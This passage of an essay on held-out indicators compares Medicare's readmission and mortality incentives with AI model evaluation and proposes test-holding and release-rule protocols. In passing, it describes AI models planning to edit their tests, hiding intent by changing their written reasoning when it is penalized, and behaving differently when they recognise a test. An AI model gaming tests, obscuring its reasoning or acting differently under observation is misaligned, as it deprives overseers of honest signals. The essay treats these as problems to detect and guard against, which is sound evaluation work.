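When an indicator reveals harm, the evaluator can add it to the target, which gives people a reason to reduce the harm, or keep it separate, which preserves it as a check. Medicare faces this choice with patient deaths. The evidence that its Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP) increased deaths is disputed, but even the possibility raises the question of why a hospital should lose more money over readmissions than over deaths.

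In March 2019, MedPAC recommended replacing Medicare's hospital quality programs, including the HRRP, with a single hospital value incentive program. The version MedPAC modeled covers readmissions, mortality, spending per patient, patient experience and hospital-acquired conditions. It gives hospitals equal incentives to improve readmissions, mortality and patient experience.

The main argument for the change is that it would correct an imbalance. MedPAC has long held that the readmission incentive is too large. Unlike the HRRP, the proposed program would count a patient's death at home against the hospital.

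The proposal would also remove some of the HRRP's weaknesses. It sets fixed targets in advance, so every hospital could succeed, whereas the HRRP compares hospitals with each other. It measures readmissions and deaths across all conditions, which gives larger numbers that vary less by chance. Hospitals could choose which conditions to work on. The broader measure should also be less sensitive to coding instructions like the one that moved patients from pneumonia to COPD, because those patients would stay in the total.

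Equal incentives for two measures do not give a death the same weight as a readmission, however. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are readmitted and 80 die. If it then avoids 20 readmissions but five more patients die, readmissions fall by 10% and deaths rise by 6.25%. A program that weighted percentage changes equally would still give the hospital a better score, as long as there were fewer than eight extra deaths. Whoever designs the score has to decide how many avoided readmissions could justify one death, if any number could.

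The argument against the proposal is that paying hospitals more for low mortality would make mortality a less reliable check. Hospitals can hardly hide deaths, but they can lower the adjusted rate by recording more illnesses. MedPAC itself attributes part of the fall in adjusted mortality between 2010 and 2017 to coding. A larger reward would give hospitals more reason to code this way or to avoid patients who are likely to die. A measure covering all conditions could also hide a rise in heart failure deaths if deaths from other conditions fell.

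Adding deaths to the target with more weight seems right, given how serious the harm would be. The loss of deaths as a held-out check would be limited, because Medicare already rewards low mortality separately. Medicare could keep publishing unadjusted deaths for each condition, which hospitals cannot improve through more thorough coding. As a new check, it could measure an outcome that does not affect payment, such as how well a random sample of patients can look after themselves a month after admission.

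A model's written reasoning, by contrast, is a poor training target because the model can easily change what it writes without changing what it does, as Google's training run showed. Developers also have few other ways to learn why a model acted as it did, so penalizing its reasoning risks losing that information without stopping the behavior.

Often the best response is to repair the original target and leave the indicator alone. If a model's reasoning shows that it plans to edit its tests, the developer can make the test files impossible to edit. If observation stays rise as readmissions fall, Medicare can count those stays as readmissions. The evaluator can then check whether the indicator improves without anyone rewarding it.

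### Protecting the indicator

The people who optimize the system should not control the held-out indicator. An engineer who sees which hidden tests failed will naturally fix those cases, and the score will rise even if similar cases still fail. A separate team should keep the tests and report only the overall result, and its pay should not depend on whether the release goes ahead. Hospital data need the same separation. For instance, an outside organization could survey patients instead of relying on the hospital's own records.

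Withholding the individual cases has a drawback, because engineers cannot repair a fault they know nothing about. The people who hold the cases can describe the general problem, such as errors in orders sent abroad, and let the engineers write their own tests for it. The holders can also release each case once they stop using it in the check.

Every consultation gives something away, even if the answer is only pass or fail, since the developer can keep the changes that pass. The holders should therefore set a limit in advance and record each use. A company might divide its tests as follows:

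| Tests | Who sees the results | How often | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development tests | Engineers, in full | At any time | Remain part of the target |
| Periodic check | Holders, who give engineers the overall score | Once a month | Holders replace a quarter of the cases every three months |
| Final check | The person who decides on the release | Once per release | Engineers receive the cases, and holders write new ones |

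Replacing the held-out cases prevents the old ones from gradually shaping the system, but scores on the old and new cases can't be compared unless the holders also run the same version of the system on both. Medicare has less freedom to replace its indicators, because it needs consistent figures over many years. It could keep counting deaths the same way while changing which patients it surveys and which medical records it audits.

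New cases don't help if the system can still recognize them as tests. The holders should draw new cases from real work where possible and compare the results with a sample of ordinary use. They could also run some cases with and without a statement that the system is being tested, as peralice did. A large difference would mean the ordinary score is probably not a good estimate of behavior in use.

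The 20 versions show why the final check must play no part in choosing the version. Its result is a fair estimate only the first time it is used. If a version fails and the developer changes it, the next decision needs a new final check, so the people holding the checks should prepare more than one before they start.

Finally, the developer should write down what result will stop the release. OpenAI had no such rule when its testers raised doubts about the GPT-4o update. The rule should name the indicator, the number of cases, the largest acceptable harm and the person who will apply it.

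For example, a company might decide in advance to release a new version only if the 95% confidence interval for the increase in broken features lies entirely below 2 percentage points. Suppose the old version breaks existing features in 3% of tasks and the new one in 4%. With 1,000 separate tasks for each version, the interval runs from −0.6 to 2.6 points, so the company stops the release, even though the increase is not statistically significant. With 4,000 tasks each, the interval runs from 0.2 to 1.8 points, so the release goes ahead. The new version is clearly somewhat worse, but the company had already decided to accept harm of this size. If it had waited to see the results before setting a rule, it could have justified a release in both cases, citing the lack of significance in the first and the small size of the harm in the second.

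The rule should also cover an unclear result, for example by allowing one larger test of a stated size. If a senior manager can override the rule, the manager should have to give the reasons in writing to someone outside the project.

Medicare could write such a rule before sepsis readmissions begin to affect penalties in fiscal 2030. If it first applied the penalty to a random half of hospitals, it could state how large an increase in deaths among their sepsis and pneumonia patients, counted from admission, would delay the penalty at the other half.
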